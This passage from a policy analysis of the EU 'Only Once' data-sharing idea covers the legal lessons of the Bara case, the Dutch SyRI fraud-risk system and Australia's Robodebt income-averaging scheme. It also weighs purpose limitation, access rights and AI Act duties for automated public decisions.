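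The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, contains similar duties to inform people. Complying need not be expensive. Romania could have passed a law that named the income data, the recipient and the purpose, or the two authorities could have told taxpayers about the transfer. An "Only Once" system could tell people about transfers on the form itself, as long as legislators had decided beforehand which authorities would receive which data.

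### SyRI: linked databases and a secret risk model

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a Dutch government system for finding possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax office, the immigration service and labour inspectors could ask the social affairs minister to link their files. The rules listed 17 categories of data, including taxes, debts, housing, education, pensions and business activities.

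According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the system worked as follows:

1. The participating authorities agreed on a project, usually in one neighbourhood, and sent their files to a foundation that handles data for municipalities.
2. The foundation replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes and linked the files.
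3. Software compared the linked data with a "risk model", a list of warning signs that each earned points. The less likely a sign was to occur, the more points it earned.
4. If the points passed a threshold, the foundation restored the names and sent the data to analysts at the labour inspectorate.
5. The analysts removed false alarms. For the remaining cases, the minister issued a "risk report", which told the authorities that a person or company was worth investigating.

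One possible warning sign was that a benefit recipient had told the tax office, but not the municipality, about a bank account with savings. Companies could also receive a risk report, and the government told the court that it was developing a separate model for certain companies.

A coalition of civil rights groups sued, and the largest Dutch trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 the court struck down the SyRI rules because they violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government may interfere with this right only where necessary and proportionate.

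The judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that fraud was a serious problem and that authorities should use new technology against it. They did not require proof in advance that SyRI would work, although the coalition argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing.

The main objection was that nobody outside the government could check the system. The government kept the model secret, even from the court, so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. The rules did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report about them, so it was hard to see how they could defend themselves. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. Without seeing the model, the judges could not rule out that it treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

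The judges also objected to the amount of data, writing that it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each authority decided whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent body reviewed the combination beforehand.

The government described the software as a simple decision tree and denied that it learned from data. The judges could not verify this but assumed for their ruling that it was true, while noting that the legislation left room for machine learning later. Replacing AI with fixed rules would therefore not have made SyRI lawful, because secret rules would have been just as hard to challenge.

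The court left in force a separate article that lets the same authorities exchange data to fight fraud. It also distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch judges had allowed authorities to link a limited set of data and use objective criteria to choose whom to inspect. If "Only Once" shared a short, public list of fields for stated purposes, it would resemble those earlier cases more than SyRI.

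### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australian employers tell the tax office how much they pay each employee. The department that paid welfare benefits was already comparing these figures with the incomes that recipients declared. Under a new scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, it continued to do so but made the employers' figures the "primary source" for claiming debts, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes this phrase from the report of a later public inquiry.

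The tax data covered long periods, often a whole year, but benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so the department's software divided the income evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose Ruth earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job and spends the other half of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

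| | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Deduction per fortnight | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

Ruth owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $5,850. The employer reported the right amount, the tax office recorded it correctly and Ruth told the truth. The false debt comes entirely from converting a yearly figure into fortnightly ones.

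Averaging can fail even for someone who receives benefits all year. If a recipient earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the correct benefits are $0 and $600. Averaging assigns $1,000 of income to each fortnight, which gives a benefit of $150 each time, or $300 in total. The software would then calculate a $300 debt, even though it used the correct total income. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many benefit recipients do casual or seasonal work.

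This was a fixed formula rather than modern AI, and it worked as officials had designed it to. Better software could not have worked out the fortnightly amounts from the yearly total, which does not show how the money was divided over the year.

The department asked recipients to explain the difference. If they did not send enough information, it treated the estimate as a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

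Recipients brought a class action, in which the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. In 2021 Justice Murphy declared decisions to raise these debts invalid if the department had relied only on the averages and had no evidence that the person earned a steady income. The declaration did not forbid the department to compare its records with tax data. A mismatch could still justify asking for payslips, but it did not prove a debt.

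In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) recounts that the proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department continued to use it.

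Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million. At the time, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The public inquiry then released thousands of documents, which recipients used to claim that officials had known this or recklessly ignored it. The claim never went to trial, because in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. This settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a debt claim contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

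### Which company data the law protects

Data protection law protects people, including sole traders, company owners, directors and staff, but it usually does not cover a limited company's turnover or total headcount. A figure's legal status can therefore depend on who reports it. A self-employed designer's income of €40,000 is personal data, as in Bara, but a limited company's profit of €40,000 usually is not.

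The metal-parts manufacturer's total of 60 employees is not personal data either, but the payroll file used to calculate it is. The Dutch method of sending finished figures therefore has a legal advantage over the Estonian method of sending raw data. Authorities that exchange only totals can mostly avoid data protection law, which they would have to comply with for every employee if they exchanged payroll records.

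Company figures have other protection, which varies between countries and types of data:

| Rule | What it protects | What it means for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Tax secrecy | What the tax office learns about taxpayers, including companies | The tax office generally needs a law that allows it to pass the data on |
| Statistical confidentiality | Survey answers that could identify a person or company | Under EU law, statistics offices may use data collected only for European statistics for no other purpose without consent |
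| Business secrecy | Sensitive information such as costs, prices and customers | Officials may use it for their work but must not disclose it to competitors or the public |

The coalition against SyRI argued that the tax office had broken its duty of confidentiality by supplying data, but the court based its ruling on the right to private life. A limited company that objected to "Only Once" might have to rely on secrecy rules, because the duty to inform people, which was at issue in the Bara case, would not cover most of its data.

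Statistical confidentiality also affects where a company could file. The tax office may give the statistics office data if the law allows it, as happens in Estonia, but the statistics office generally may not send survey answers back. Companies answer more honestly when they know their answers cannot lead to a tax audit. "Only Once" therefore could not simply fill in a company's tax return from its latest survey answers. The company would first have to report the figure to the tax office or to a shared portal.

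### Purpose limitation and the 2017 opinion

When authorities share personal data, they need a legal basis for the transfer and must also comply with purpose limitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU institutions on data protection, applied both requirements to the once-only principle in 2017. The occasion was the draft law for the Once-Only Technical System (OOTS). The EDPS's *Opinion 8/2017* (2017) discusses three possible legal bases:

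- Consent gives people control, but it must be free. A sole trader may feel unable to refuse a tax office.
- A legal obligation works if a law requires the transfer and specifies the purpose, the type of data and the recipients.
- A public task also needs a law, but the law can let the authority decide whether to share. People then have the right to object.

For regular exchanges, the EDPS recommends a law with specific safeguards. A general clause that let every authority reuse everything would not be enough.

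Under purpose limitation, an authority may use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the authority has to consider how closely the two purposes are connected, how people supplied the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned and what safeguards exist.

Suppose the metal-parts manufacturer sends its payroll file to the social insurance fund. The GDPR treats statistics as a compatible purpose if there are safeguards, so the statistics office could probably use the file to calculate full-time posts if it also had a legal basis. The environmental regulator needs only a headcount for the factory, so the fund should send it that number rather than 60 employees' records. If a benefits office wanted the file to check whether half-time workers had declared all their wages, the consequences for those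 workers could be serious and compatibility would be much harder to show.

An incompatible use requires consent or a law that is necessary and proportionate for one of the public interests listed in the GDPR, such as fighting crime or collecting taxes. The EDPS calls saving time and reducing administrative burden worthwhile aims, but points out that they are not on the list and do not by themselves justify an exception.

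This is awkward for "Only Once", because a government can more easily justify an exception for catching tax fraud than for saving a shopkeeper from filling in a form. However, many uses that reduce paperwork probably need no exception. If an authority uses a sole trader's address to fill in a form that the trader has to submit anyway, the new purpose is close to the original one and the risk is small. The legal difficulties grow when authorities share detailed records or use them to make decisions against someone.

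The EDPS's opinion is not binding and concerned OOTS, but it applies even more strongly to "Only Once", because background sharing would remove some of the user control that the EDPS welcomed in OOTS.

The EDPS also cited a study for the Commission that found that authorities still collect a lot of data they no longer need. It recommended reviewing this practice before authorities start sharing data. That would reduce the number of reports without the legal problems of sharing.

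### The right to see and correct data

Under the GDPR, people can ask an authority for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. An authority that corrects a record must also tell the other authorities to which it sent the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Limited companies have no such general right under data protection law, although other laws may let them see or amend particular records. If the Commission wanted every business to be able to check shared data, a law on "Only Once" would have to provide for this. The EDPS suggested dashboards showing people when one authority had passed their data to another, possibly with phone alerts. Estonia's data tracker offers a similar service for personal data.

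If a system converts figures, its dashboard would also have to show the converted figures. Ruth could have checked her tax record and found the correct total of $26,000. To discover the mistake, she needed to see that the benefits office had converted that total to $1,000 a fortnight.

### Which AI Act duties could apply

The EU's AI Act would not cover a formula like Robodebt's. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably also exclude SyRI as the Dutch government described it. The act could cover a language model or a program that learns from past reports, but the duties depend on what an authority uses it for:

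| Use of AI | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits | Forbidden if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | 2 February 2025 |
| Answering companies' questions through a chatbot | The provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
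| Deciding whether people receive, keep or must repay essential public benefits | "High-risk" rules | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments adopted in 2026. Systems that public authorities already use when the rules take effect have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

Under these rules, an authority must have trained staff oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses AI in decisions about them. Before using the system, the authority must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and register the use in an EU database. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them.

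Most AI uses that would help companies under "Only Once" are not on the high-risk list. Assigning an industry code, reading a turnover figure from a report or converting a headcount would normally bring none of the duties attached to high-risk systems. Under the act, tax and customs authorities' AI tools for administrative proceedings also do not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Software that selects companies for a tax audit could therefore fall outside the strictest rules, even though a mistake might cause a company weeks of work.

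The duties could still arise when the data concern a company's staff. If a benefits office used AI to compare employers' payroll reports with benefit claims and decide who had to repay money, the system would probably be high-risk. An AI version of Robodebt would therefore be covered in the EU, but the original would not, because simple division caused its harm. To prevent similar errors, legislators would need rules for all automated decisions, with or without AI.

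### The worry about enforcement

Companies may fear that authorities will use the data they supply for one purpose to penalise them for something else. The worry is reasonable, because all three cases involved enforcement, with Romania collecting contributions, the Netherlands looking for fraud and Australia claiming debts. Von der Leyen's proposal does not rule out such use. The Hague court warned that people may become less willing to provide data if they do not trust the government to protect their privacy, and companies might react similarly.

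Supporters of sharing can reply that a law can limit which data each authority receives, logs can record every access, and authorities make fewer mistakes if they use the same up-to-date figure. Honest companies also benefit when authorities catch competitors that underpay taxes or hide staff.

Limits are the most convincing part of this reply, since the Dutch and EU courts both objected to how authorities shared data without ruling out sharing itself. Logs help only if somebody outside the authority can check them. SyRI already had coded names, confidentiality duties and deadlines for deleting data, but the judges found these safeguards insufficient because neither the court nor the people concerned could see how the system selected its targets.

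The claim that sharing improves accuracy is weaker. Sharing can remove typing errors and outdated addresses, but in Robodebt the authority misused a correct shared figure. AI that converts figures can also introduce errors.

Giving companies a chance to object would not be enough either, because Australia asked recipients to explain the difference and then treated missing answers as proof. Authorities could instead be required to show the company both the original figure and their calculation, and to find further evidence before demanding money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, explanations in plain language, and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. It also called for legal advice on the whole chain of data exchange between the tax and benefits offices, since each step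 can look harmless on its own.

A complete ban on using shared data for enforcement would be hard to defend, because an authority might have to ignore evidence of serious fraud that it already held. "Only Once" could instead adapt the fraud exception in the draft EU Inc. law. Authorities would share routine data automatically to fill in forms, but an inspector who wanted the data for an investigation would have to record a specific reason and request it separately.
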